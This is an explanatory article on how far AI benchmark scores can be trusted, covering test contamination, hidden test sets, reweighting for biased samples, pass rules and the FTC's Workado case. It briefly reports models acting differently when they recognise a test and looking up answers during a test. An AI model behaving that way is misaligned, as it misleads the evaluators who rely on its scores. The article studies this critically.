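Developers of the leading models may have filtered their training data more carefully, or their models may have learned enough arithmetic not to need remembered answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for just that one. Strong models also have less to gain from memory, since a model that can solve 95 percent of such problems unaided can add at most 5 points. Even the affected models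 had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination explains only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, a sign that it was in their training data, tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8k problems, showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on problems similar to those in GSM8k, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8k scores.

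Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from the same kind of conversation, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would make a similar gain on the live leaderboard.

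### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

SWE-bench Verified was the best-documented case of contamination by 2026. Its 500 tasks come from public programs, and the fixes to those programs are public too. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the test set.

OpenAI had one model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over as many as 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original correction or exact details of the task description. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID number.

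Such recall proves that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores. The size of the gain depends partly on faults in the test. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the faulty tasks require details that the description omits, such as a particular function name. A programmer working only from the description could therefore write a correct solution and still fail, while a model that remembers the original correction could pass. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks among the test's 500, so a model without such memories would struggle to score much above 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

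In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect by disguising the programs. They renamed files and functions throughout each program, changing "QuerySet" to "LedgerSuite", for example. They also reworded the task, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the fault. The programs still worked as before and had the same faults.

| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised | Change |
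|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the most signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |

The researchers tried each change separately on three models. The new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the task lowered them by at most 2 points. An evaluator who only reworded the questions would therefore have missed most of the effect.

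Misleading names could make a program harder to understand even for someone who had never seen the original. The tasks in the last row of the table help check for this, because they are newer than the model. Their solve rate is rather weak evidence, because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 tasks, and a loss in the same proportion as on the old tasks would have been only four or five of them. The number of steps is more convincing, because the disguise made the model take 76 percent more steps on the old tasks but only 8 percent more on the new ones.

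Chen and colleagues also found signs of recall for more than 65 percent of the tasks in every model they questioned. But a model may remember a well-known program in general rather than the answer to a test task. That kind of memory helps a buyer whose programmers work with the same program, but not one whose code is private.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. Scores on the test's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit led it to estimate that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so the faults can lower or raise a score.

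In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would need careful interpretation, because the cleaner tasks may also be easier or harder than the rest.

### Why contamination is hard to rule out

An outsider usually can't search a company's training data, so evidence that a model has seen a test has to come from the model's behaviour or from the web. These two sources can disagree widely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, the broad test of school and professional knowledge. In science and mathematics, web searches missed about 38 percentage points of the memorisation found in the models' behaviour. Rewording questions lowered accuracy most in the most contaminated subjects, so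 memorisation may explain part of the drops that Lunardi and colleagues saw when they did the same.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) suggests giving a model the same task in several separate sessions. If the model has memorised a solution, it should produce the same one every time, whereas solutions it works out afresh should vary. An easy task with one obvious solution could cause a false alarm. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the established detection methods as noisy and contested.

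The survey also describes search-time contamination, in which a model with web access finds the answers during the test. This can inflate the score even if none of the questions were in the training data. Answers to public tests reach the web through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

### Hidden test sets

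Keeping a test secret prevents many of these problems. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k when they published their results, but to test models that run only on company servers, they had to send the questions to those companies. They held back a few extra questions in case the others leaked.

In July, NIST (2026) launched a larger programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations that own unpublished data can provide a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests in a sequestered environment, so developers never get the data. It plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty and to expand the programme from three tests to hundreds. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three, which all require a model to interpret images.

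| Task | Test cases | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A developer who never has the questions can't train on them or look up the answers. NIST and the data provider set the test, so a seller can't choose the questions its system handles best. NIST also posts the results for every submitted system under the name of the organisation that submitted it, which makes it harder to publicise one good score and hide a series of failures.

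Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting, since the imaginary guesser needed only his scores. A developer who submits many versions to a hidden test can still adjust to it, though more slowly if NIST takes a long time to return each score. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tasks, which outsiders can't do with a hidden test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their procedure.

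A model may also answer differently when it recognises that an input looks like a test, so even a new, hidden test can misrepresent how the model behaves in use. Anthropic reports cases in which a model recognised the test it was taking.

Hidden test data can still be unrepresentative. AITE's datasets come from volunteers, and in the early phases NIST will select them partly by how easily it can add them to the programme. With 3,000 public safety images, a model's accuracy would have a standard error below 1 percentage point, provided the images are independent. But a fire service considering the model would still need to know where the images came from, and how often its own cameras show fire, smoke or neither.

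## Correcting a score for biased sampling, and the limits of correction

A fire service that knows how often its cameras show fire, smoke or neither can adjust a score from a test set with a different mix by giving more weight to the kinds of case that the test underrepresents. This can remove the bias completely if the evaluator knows each case's chance of entering the test set. If she has to estimate those chances, the result depends on assumptions that she can't check from the test alone.

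### Weighting by the inverse of the inclusion probability

A case that had one chance in 50 of entering the test set stands for about 50 cases in the population of use. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator therefore counts each tested case 1/πᵢ times, where πᵢ is its inclusion probability:

estimated accuracy = (sum of xᵢ/πᵢ over the test set) / N

As before, xᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and N is the size of the population. The estimator is unbiased because case i adds xᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is xᵢ.

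A sample that happens to contain many cases with large weights can push this estimate above 100 percent. The Hájek estimator prevents that by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N:

estimated accuracy = (sum of xᵢ/πᵢ) / (sum of 1/πᵢ)

The Hájek estimator has a slight bias, but it usually varies less than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when the inclusion probabilities are very unequal, and the evaluator needs to know only their relative sizes. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested both estimators on models that recognise duplicated program code. Both used samples of 200 cases drawn by the same rule, which favoured cases that looked risky by one of seven measures. With one measure, the typical error was 35 points for Horvitz–Thompson and 6 for Hájek. With the other six, their errors differed by at most 2 points.

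In the earlier example, 70 percent of cases in use are easy and 30 percent are hard. Easy cases are twice as likely as hard ones to enter the test set, so each hard case gets a weight of 2 and each easy case a weight of 1.

| Cases | Tested | Right | Weight | Weighted total | Weighted right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,235 | 7,576 | 1 | 8,235 | 7,576 |
| Hard | 1,765 | 918 | 2 | 3,530 | 1,836 |
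| All | 10,000 | 8,494 | | 11,765 | 9,412 |

The unweighted score is 84.9 percent. The weighted score is 9,412/11,765, or 80.0 percent, which is the model's accuracy in use. The same method recovered the rain model's scores from the rain-rich test set.

Unequal weights cost some precision. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted items that would be as informative is

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

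which gives about 9,000 in this example. Without weights, the bias made the same 10,000 items worth only about 65 random ones. The approximation is a little generous here, because the model's results vary more on hard cases, which have the larger weights. If the number of hard cases in the test is left to chance, the exact figure is about 7,300.

### When the inclusion probabilities are unknown

Most test sets come without inclusion probabilities. Post-stratification instead divides the cases into groups and uses each group's share of the population, taken from an outside count:

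estimated accuracy = sum over groups of (share in use × accuracy on the group)

For the easy and hard cases, this again gives 80 percent. Holding the shares fixed also removes the chance variation in the mix, so the 10,000 items now have an effective sample size of about 9,350.

Weighting corrects a score only if the groups capture what drove the selection. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) explains that weighting can't remove bias from selection within a group. If an evaluator groups documents by length, and easy documents are equally common among long and short ones, her adjusted score will still be 84.9 percent.

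Nobody has a count of every kind of photograph or sound recording that a model will meet. Importance weighting uses a collection of unlabelled cases from actual use instead. The weight of a test case with input x is a density ratio:

w(x) = how common such inputs are in use / how common they are in the test set

One way to estimate a test case's weight is to train a classifier to distinguish the test set from a collection of cases from actual use. If the two collections are the same size and the classifier gives a test case a 75 percent chance of coming from actual use, that case's weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3. The method corrects only for selection on inputs, not for selection on outcomes.

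In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of estimating the density ratio. They had 1,620 ten-second recordings from 15 kinds of place, all labelled, so they knew the model's true accuracy. They then pretended that only some of the recordings, from 50 to 1,550, had labels, and used five strategies to choose which. They ran each combination 500 times.

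One estimator was logistic regression, a simple classifier of the kind just described. Another, kernel density estimation, measures how densely each collection's recordings cluster around a given recording. The third, the nearest-neighbour method, uses the distance from that recording to the closest ones in each collection. All three used the audio model's internal representation of the sound.

Two of the strategies choose recordings far from those already chosen, which made the unweighted score too low. With up to 300 labels, logistic regression brought it close to the true score, while the other two estimators corrected only part of the error. Another strategy divides the recordings into clusters and takes the most central recording from each. With this strategy, logistic regression overshot badly and the other two estimators came close to the true score. With random selection, the unweighted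 score was right on average, and the other two estimators pushed it slightly too high when there were few labels.

No estimator corrected the bias from uncertainty sampling, which selects the recordings that the model is least sure about. A likely reason is that recordings the model was sure about had no chance of being selected until the number of labels was large, and weighting cannot make up for missing cases.

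Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that weighting consistently gives more realistic estimates. The best estimator depended on how they had chosen the recordings, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true accuracy can't tell whether her correction has overshot. They also call random sampling unreliable because its results vary so much from run to run, but an evaluator can calculate that variation. With 300 labeled recordings chosen at random, the standard error is at most 2.9 percentage points, whatever the model's accuracy.

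### Drawing the test set from live operation

If a model is already in service or on trial, the evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the inclusion probabilities herself. She records the inputs the model receives, draws some at random and pays people to label them. Stratified sampling makes better use of a fixed labelling budget. She sorts the inputs into groups (strata), draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's accuracy by its share of the inputs.

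*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes Neyman allocation, the best way to divide the labels among groups if the variation within each group is known. Each group gets labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its marks. With the same easy and hard cases and 200 labels, the options compare as follows.

| Design | Easy | Hard | Standard error | Equivalent random labels |
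|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 140 | about 60 | 2.8 points | 200 |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 140 | 60 | 2.5 | 253 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 112 | 88 | 2.4 | 277 |

Evaluators don't know in advance which inputs are hard, so they use a substitute for difficulty, such as the model's confidence. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two models that steer a car, with 200 labels each. Six of the methods, including simple random sampling, estimated accuracy about equally well but differed more in how many mistakes they found. On handwritten digits, simple random sampling found about 15 misread digits on average. Sampling images in proportion to the model's lack of confidence found about 70, and weighting kept the accuracy estimate unbiased.

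This matters most when failures are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) reports on a year of daily samples from an online service. Favouring items that a model had scored as risky made the share of violating items in the samples 6 to 11 times as large, without adding any labels.

This approach is risky because a single mistake can get an extreme weight. If 200 examples are chosen with equal probability, each mistake adds half a percentage point to the estimated error rate. With unequal probabilities, a mistake that had a hundredth of the average chance of selection adds 50 points. Guerriero and colleagues saw such spikes with one of the two weaker methods, when the model had been confident about an image and wrong. Capping the weights would limit the spikes but bring back some bias.

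Results from one kind of model may not hold for another. Asgari and colleagues repeated the comparison, with additional methods, on 17 models that analyse program code. Simple random sampling had a typical error of 2.5 to 3.4 points, depending on the task. The best method, stratified sampling with groups spread over the whole range of risk scores, had errors of 1.9 to 3.3 points. One method that had matched random sampling on images was off by 6 to 17 points on code. Random sampling is therefore a safe default, and the more elaborate designs are modestly more precise if they work.

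### A few human labels and many automatic ones

An AI judge can mark every live case cheaply, but its marks may be systematically too high or too low. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct it:

estimate = average automatic mark on the unlabelled cases + average of (human mark − automatic mark) on the labelled cases

Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tried this on 568 records of AI agents at work. Experts had judged 52.5 percent of the records unsafe, while an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged about 65.5 percent. In each of 1,000 trials, they kept 100 expert labels and hid the rest. The 90 percent intervals that combined these labels with the judge's marks contained the true rate about 90 percent of the time. They were 13.1 to 13.7 percentage points wide, compared with 16.4 for the 100 expert labels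 alone. Matching that width without the judge would have taken 143 to 157 expert labels. The judge's marks alone gave an interval 6.6 points wide, but it was centred 13 points from the true rate.

A poor judge can make the basic formula worse than using no judge at all. Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task after grading a tenth of the questions, and used an older mathematics model's results on the same questions as the automatic marks. The typical error rose from 8.2 to 10.6 points. The usual remedy is a tuned version:

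estimate = average human mark + λ × (average automatic mark on unlabelled cases − average automatic mark on labelled cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's automatic marks. The best value depends on how closely those marks follow the human ones. Kawano and colleagues estimated λ from the data and got an error of 8.0 points.

If unlabelled cases are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and automatic marks. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive this in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* for comparisons between two systems, where the relevant correlation is between the difference in the systems' human marks and the difference in their automatic marks. The AI safety judge's marks had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' marks, so it could save at most about 35 percent of the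 labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also uses the automatic marks to group cases into strata before anyone labels them.

None of this corrects for bias in which cases get human labels. Suppose a judge is 20 points too generous on conversations that drew a complaint and 5 points too generous on the rest, and 10 percent of conversations drew a complaint. The right correction is 6.5 points. If people label only the conversations with complaints, the formula subtracts 20, and the estimate is 13.5 points too low. Martinon and colleagues state that their software assumes the labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same population. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) extends the approach to tests whose outputs or human raters differ from those in use, for example because some raters dropped out.

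### Bounds for what the test can't show

Some cases have no chance of entering a test set, such as patients whom doctors would never send for a biopsy. Weighting can't represent them, but their share of the population limits how much they can matter. If a share u of the population could never be tested, and the model's accuracy on the rest is a, then

(1 − u) × a ≤ overall accuracy ≤ (1 − u) × a + u

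The lower limit assumes that the model gets every untestable case wrong, and the upper limit assumes that it gets them all right. If 10 percent of the population could never be tested and the model scores 90 percent on the rest, its overall accuracy lies between 81 and 91 percent. More test cases would not narrow this range. If the 90 percent came from a random test of 1,000 cases, sampling error would widen it to about 79 to 93 percent.

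Economists and statisticians call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range instead of a single number. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) traces the term to the economist Charles Manski. A verifier can narrow the range further by assuming something about the missing cases. If she needs 85 percent overall, the model must get at least 40 percent of the untestable cases right, and she can judge whether that is plausible.

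This is a simple sensitivity analysis, which *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes as finding how far an assumption can fail before a result becomes uninformative. The same reasoning works when selection depended on something nobody recorded. Let k be the number of times as likely a case was to enter the test set if the model gets it right than if the model gets it wrong. Then

odds of a right answer in use = odds in the test / k

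In the example with easy and hard cases, k is 1.41. The test score of 84.9 percent corresponds to odds of 5.6 to 1, and dividing by 1.41 gives 4 to 1, or 80 percent accuracy in use. A test score of 90 percent corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so if k could be anywhere from one half to 2, the accuracy in use is between 82 and 95 percent. A buyer who needs 85 percent will get it as long as k is below about 1.6.

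She can't determine k from test results, but she can compare it with the effects of recorded factors. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* makes this comparison informally. If known factors such as age and hospital each account for a k of 1.1, a hidden factor would have to be much stronger to reach 1.6. For medical models, *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates a limit on the error when only some of the factors behind the selection are known. The estimates improved as more factors were known, but worked fairly well with only one.

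### Whether a collected test set supports any error rate

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that there is little statistical foundation for judging image models by withheld test sets. Products that could kill people need very low failure rates, such as one failure per billion flight hours for a key aircraft part, so estimates of those rates need small margins of error. Sampling theory provides such margins for random samples. But the population is every picture the model might receive, and nobody can list those pictures to draw a random sample from them. Developers instead choose some classes and fill each one with pictures from search engines or their own cameras, a method survey statisticians call quota sampling.

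In a quota sample, nobody knows the correlation between inclusion and correctness. If it could take any possible value, the typical error can be as large as 50 points, however many pictures the test contains. Goldman and Tsotsos also reject weighting, because it requires reliable outside data on the population and because pictures that aren't on the internet can't enter a test set collected there. They recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy.

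The argument is right that the usual margins of error on such test sets cover only error due to chance. But a verifier needs to know only about the pictures that one product will receive, not every possible picture, and the operator can often record those and sample them at random. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays from one hospital in one year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, if X-rays change little from year to year. They regard such cases as exceptions, which is fair for published image benchmarks and products that nobody has used yet.

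They calculate that an evaluator would have to test half of all possible images to be confident that an accuracy estimate is within 5 points of the truth. This is misleading because it assumes a correlation of 0.1 between inclusion and correctness. By Meng's limit, a correlation that large is possible only if the sample contains at least about 1 percent of the population. For a sample of a billion images from a population of 10²⁰, the correlation can't exceed about 0.000003. The bias depends on k, which has nothing to do with the size of the population. If k is between one half and 2, a model that scores 90 percent has an accuracy of 82 to 95 percent in use, even with a population of 10²⁰.

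Another approach, model-based inference, assumes that the AI model is as likely to be right about a case in use as about a test case with the same recorded features, and then predicts its accuracy on the mix of cases in use. The mixed models that Keller and colleagues fitted to benchmark results make a similar assumption about questions. Goldman and Tsotsos object that the sample can't confirm such assumptions, and that wrong ones produce intervals that are much too narrow. Kawano and colleagues recommend random samples for the same reason. Sensitivity analysis partly meets this objection because it requires only a limit on how wrong the assumption can be, though choosing that limit is still a matter of judgement.

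The argument is strongest for very low failure rates, which Goldman and Tsotsos intend it for. A k of 2 could at most double the failure rate, which a designer might allow for. Cases that can't enter the test are a more serious problem. If they made up one in 1,000 uses, the model might fail on all of them, and no test of the other cases could show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Examining how the model works might reveal a weakness, such as recognising ships by the water around them, but it wouldn't give a failure rate either.

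## What a buyer, auditor or regulator can conclude from one evaluation

A verifier has to accept or reject a model, even if her evidence only narrows its accuracy to a range. She may pass a bad model or fail a good one. How often she makes each mistake by chance depends on her passing rule and the number of test cases.

### Passing a bad model and failing a good one

Suppose a buyer needs a model that is right at least 90 percent of the time, and tests each candidate on 200 random cases of the kind it will use the model on. A candidate passes if it gets at least 180 right. A model with a true accuracy of 88 percent gets 176 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so it passes 23 percent of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 92 percent fails 12 percent of the time.

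The buyer can guard against bad models by requiring the lower limit of the 95 percent Wilson interval to reach the pass mark. If the mark is m and the test has n cases, the score then has to be at least

m + 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

With 200 cases and a mark of 90 percent, that comes to 94.2 percent, or 189 right answers.

| Rule | Cases | Right answers needed | 88% model passes | 92% model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
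| Score of at least 90% | 200 | 180 | 23% | 12% |
| Lower limit of at least 90% | 200 | 189 | 0.2% | 88% |
| Score of at least 90% | 1,700 | 1,530 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Lower limit of at least 90% | 1,700 | 1,555 | under 0.01% | 20% |

On 200 cases, the stricter rule almost never passes the bad model, but it fails the good one nearly nine times in ten. Only a larger test reduces both errors. With 1,700 cases, the simple rule looks better for these two models because each is 2 points away from the mark, but it is much weaker for models closer to the mark. On that test, a model with 89.5 percent accuracy would pass the simple rule 26 percent of the time and the stricter rule 0.4 percent of the time.

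A seller can work out how large a test to ask for. If the model's true accuracy is p, it has an 80 percent chance of passing the strict rule with about

n = ((1.96 × √(m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))/(p − m))²

cases. For a pass mark of 90 percent, this gives the following numbers.

| True accuracy | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 240 |
| 93% | 720 |
| 92% | 1,700 |
| 91% | 6,900 |

The choice of rule depends on which mistake would be worse. A hospital that can't undo the harm from a bad model should put the burden of proof on the seller. A firm that is only picking candidates for a supervised trial can use the simple rule, since the trial gives it another chance to catch a mistake.

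These error rates assume one attempt per model. If the seller can resubmit the 88 percent model on fresh cases after each failure, it has a 64 percent chance of passing the simple 200-case test within four attempts. How much to trust a pass also depends on the mix of models tested. If one model in ten has an accuracy of 92 percent and the rest have 88 percent, about 70 percent of those that pass the simple rule on 200 cases are 88 percent models. Under the strict rule, that share falls to about 11 percent, but very few models of either kind pass.

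Neither rule protects the buyer from a biased test. The earlier model is right 80 percent of the time in use but averages 84.9 percent on a test with too many easy cases. If the pass mark is 83 percent, this model passes under the strict rule about 9 percent of the time when the test has 200 cases and more than 99.9 percent of the time when it has 10,000.

### The Workado case

Workado, which sold a detector for AI-generated text, relied on a test that was large and apparently careful but used the wrong kind of text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the Arizona company, then called Content at Scale AI, had offered the detector since at least November 2022 and later sold unlimited use for $49 a month. On its website, the company advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on writing from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

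Two Norwegian students, Sivesind and Winje, not Workado, built the model. They made it for their bachelor's thesis, to detect machine-written academic text, and put it online for anyone to use. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, they say they trained their academic detectors on 20,000 research paper abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They also report this model's results on other abstracts, which allows a comparison on the same kind of text.

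| Measure | Academic text | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a mix of human and AI text | 98.2% | 74.5% (best result) |
| Share of AI text that the model recognised | 99.7% | 53.2% |

Sampling error explains almost none of this. Sivesind and Winje mention a test of 3,000 abstracts, and a score of 98.2 percent on a test of that size has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. The problem was that the abstracts did not represent the text Workado's customers were checking, which was mostly marketing copy.

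The two figures in most accounts of the case, 98 and 53 percent, come from different rows of the table. The FTC's press release of April 2025 called 53 percent the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. That comparison is fair only for AI-written text, because a coin toss would also flag half of all human-written text. If the non-academic test was half human and half AI text, and the 74.5 percent overall accuracy and the 53.2 percent accuracy on AI text come from the same run, the model recognised 2 × 74.5 − 53.2, or about 96 percent, of the human text. For a customer whose texts were 10 percent AI-written, it would then be right 91.5 percent of the time, although it would miss nearly half of the AI-written texts.

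The 53 percent figure probably doesn't measure the detector's accuracy on marketing copy either. The complaint doesn't name the non-academic texts, but the only other collection in the students' project contained Wikipedia introductions and AI versions of them from GPT-3, an older model. The FTC alleges that Workado never tested the detector on the kind of text its customers submitted. So the evidence was enough to show that the 98 percent claim lacked support, but not to establish the correct figure.

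No court examined these allegations. Workado settled, and under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 it neither admits nor denies them. For 20 years, Workado may not make claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or other evidence that qualified people have gathered objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness.

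The company must also keep records of its testing, including why the test data suit the expected uses. These records must include any test that contradicts a claim, which makes it harder to run ten tests and keep only the best result.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims already dealt with the conduct. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) also describes a duty to post an account of the evidence online. The final order refers to a provision with a matching title but does not contain one, so this duty seems to have been dropped. A customer may therefore still have to ask Workado for the evidence behind a number.

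### What current rules ask about test data

The European Union's AI Act applies much more widely than the FTC's order, which binds one company. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, test data for these systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people and the place where the system will operate. Several datasets may meet these criteria together even if none does alone. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the provider to state in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which measures of accuracy were used, but doesn't require a confidence interval.

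The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under EU product-safety law. One stated reason is that the technical standards companies would use to comply are late. Those standards may eventually specify what the articles leave open, such as how many cases are enough. Most systems on the market before these dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

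The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, whose labelling section is more detailed than the EU's articles. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe where the test data came from, how many cases there were and how experts decided the right answers, and to give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. It also asks for separate results by patient group, disease severity, site and equipment. The meaning of an input can matter too, since one hospital may record a patient's sex at birth and another the sex the patient reports.

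This guidance is a nonbinding draft from January 2025 that the FDA hasn't finalized. An earlier FDA agenda put the final version on its second-priority list, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal year 2027. The FDA is at an earlier stage with devices built on generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it asked how it should evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

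The table sets the FTC's order, the two EU articles and the FDA's labelling section against the six premises.

| Premise | FTC order | EU AI Act | FDA draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Sufficient quantity of evidence | Assessment of the quantity needed | Sample size, confidence intervals |
| Independence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Repeated measurements |
| Selection | Data sources and distribution | Data origin and collection | Data sources, study design |
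| Population | Fit with expected uses | Fit with people and setting | Sites, equipment, patient groups |
| Freshness | Overlap with training data, contrary tests | Not mentioned | Performance criteria set in advance |
| Same system | Processing of test data | Errors in the data | Settings, inputs, source of right answers |

All three cover, at least in general terms, the premise of population, which is the one that failed in the Workado case. Independence gets the least attention. A company could meet a demand for "sufficient quantity" with a thousand variants of ten questions unless someone asks where the questions came from. The FDA's draft comes closest to covering all six premises, but it mostly calls for descriptions. It doesn't cover whether the developer tried other test sets first, and readers still have to judge whether the cases described resemble their own. None of the three sets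 a pass mark or a minimum number of cases, which is reasonable for rules that cover so many products.

NIST has two relevant drafts, both voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, on testing language models with benchmarks. The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and it was still a draft in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its own guidance on it. AI 800-2 is strongest on size and on the same-system premise, because it recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, record their settings and look for bugs. Its statistics include both prediction noise and data noise, as do those in NIST's AI 800-3. An evaluator who follows them exactly still needs a separate argument that the test questions are a fair sample.

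The International Network fills some of the gaps. It recommends varying the test items so that one shared quirk can't dominate the result, calculating how many items the test needs, and using private questions to reduce contamination. It also advises checking automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample. Interpreting the results is outside its scope.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy from a single run is not enough evidence, even with good statistics. The researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Of two agents with equal accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks, which its operator can route to a person, while the other fails different tasks each time. Accuracy also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one error each. The comment suggests that 90 percent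 accuracy may be enough if a person checks the work and inadequate if nobody does. A buyer should therefore decide which errors matter, and who will catch them, before choosing a pass mark.

The second draft, NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more general. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. An assessment designed this way should draw its cases from the right population, because the organisation starts from its own use of the system. The method is flexible and leaves the organisation to make sure that its cases are numerous, independent, fairly chosen and new to the developer.

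### Proof that a test ran as reported

A buyer who can't run a test herself has to trust whoever did, and cryptography can replace part of that trust. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, a short code computed from its internal numbers. Changing any number would change the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the model. The evaluator publishes a similar commitment to the test set. After the test, the developer computes a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets anyone confirm this model gets the stated score on the test cases without seeing the model or the cases. For large models, computing the proof takes far more work than running the test.

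A cheaper method uses chips with a protected area that even the computer's owner can't tamper with. The chip runs the evaluation there and signs a report with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The signature ties the result to a particular program, which can record the codes of the model and the test set. The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has broken the chip's protection.

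Either method can show that nobody altered the score or swapped in a stronger model for the test. If the product in use carries the same code, the buyer also knows she is getting the model that was tested, which establishes part of the same-system premise. If the developer commits to the model before anyone collects the test cases, it can't have trained the model on them, which helps establish freshness.

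However, the proof takes the test cases as given, so it can be valid even if the test is biased or the answer key is wrong. The students' detector could have come with a valid proof that it scored 98.2 percent on abstracts, and it would still have failed on marketing copy. A seller could also compute proofs for ten test sets and publish only the one with the best score.

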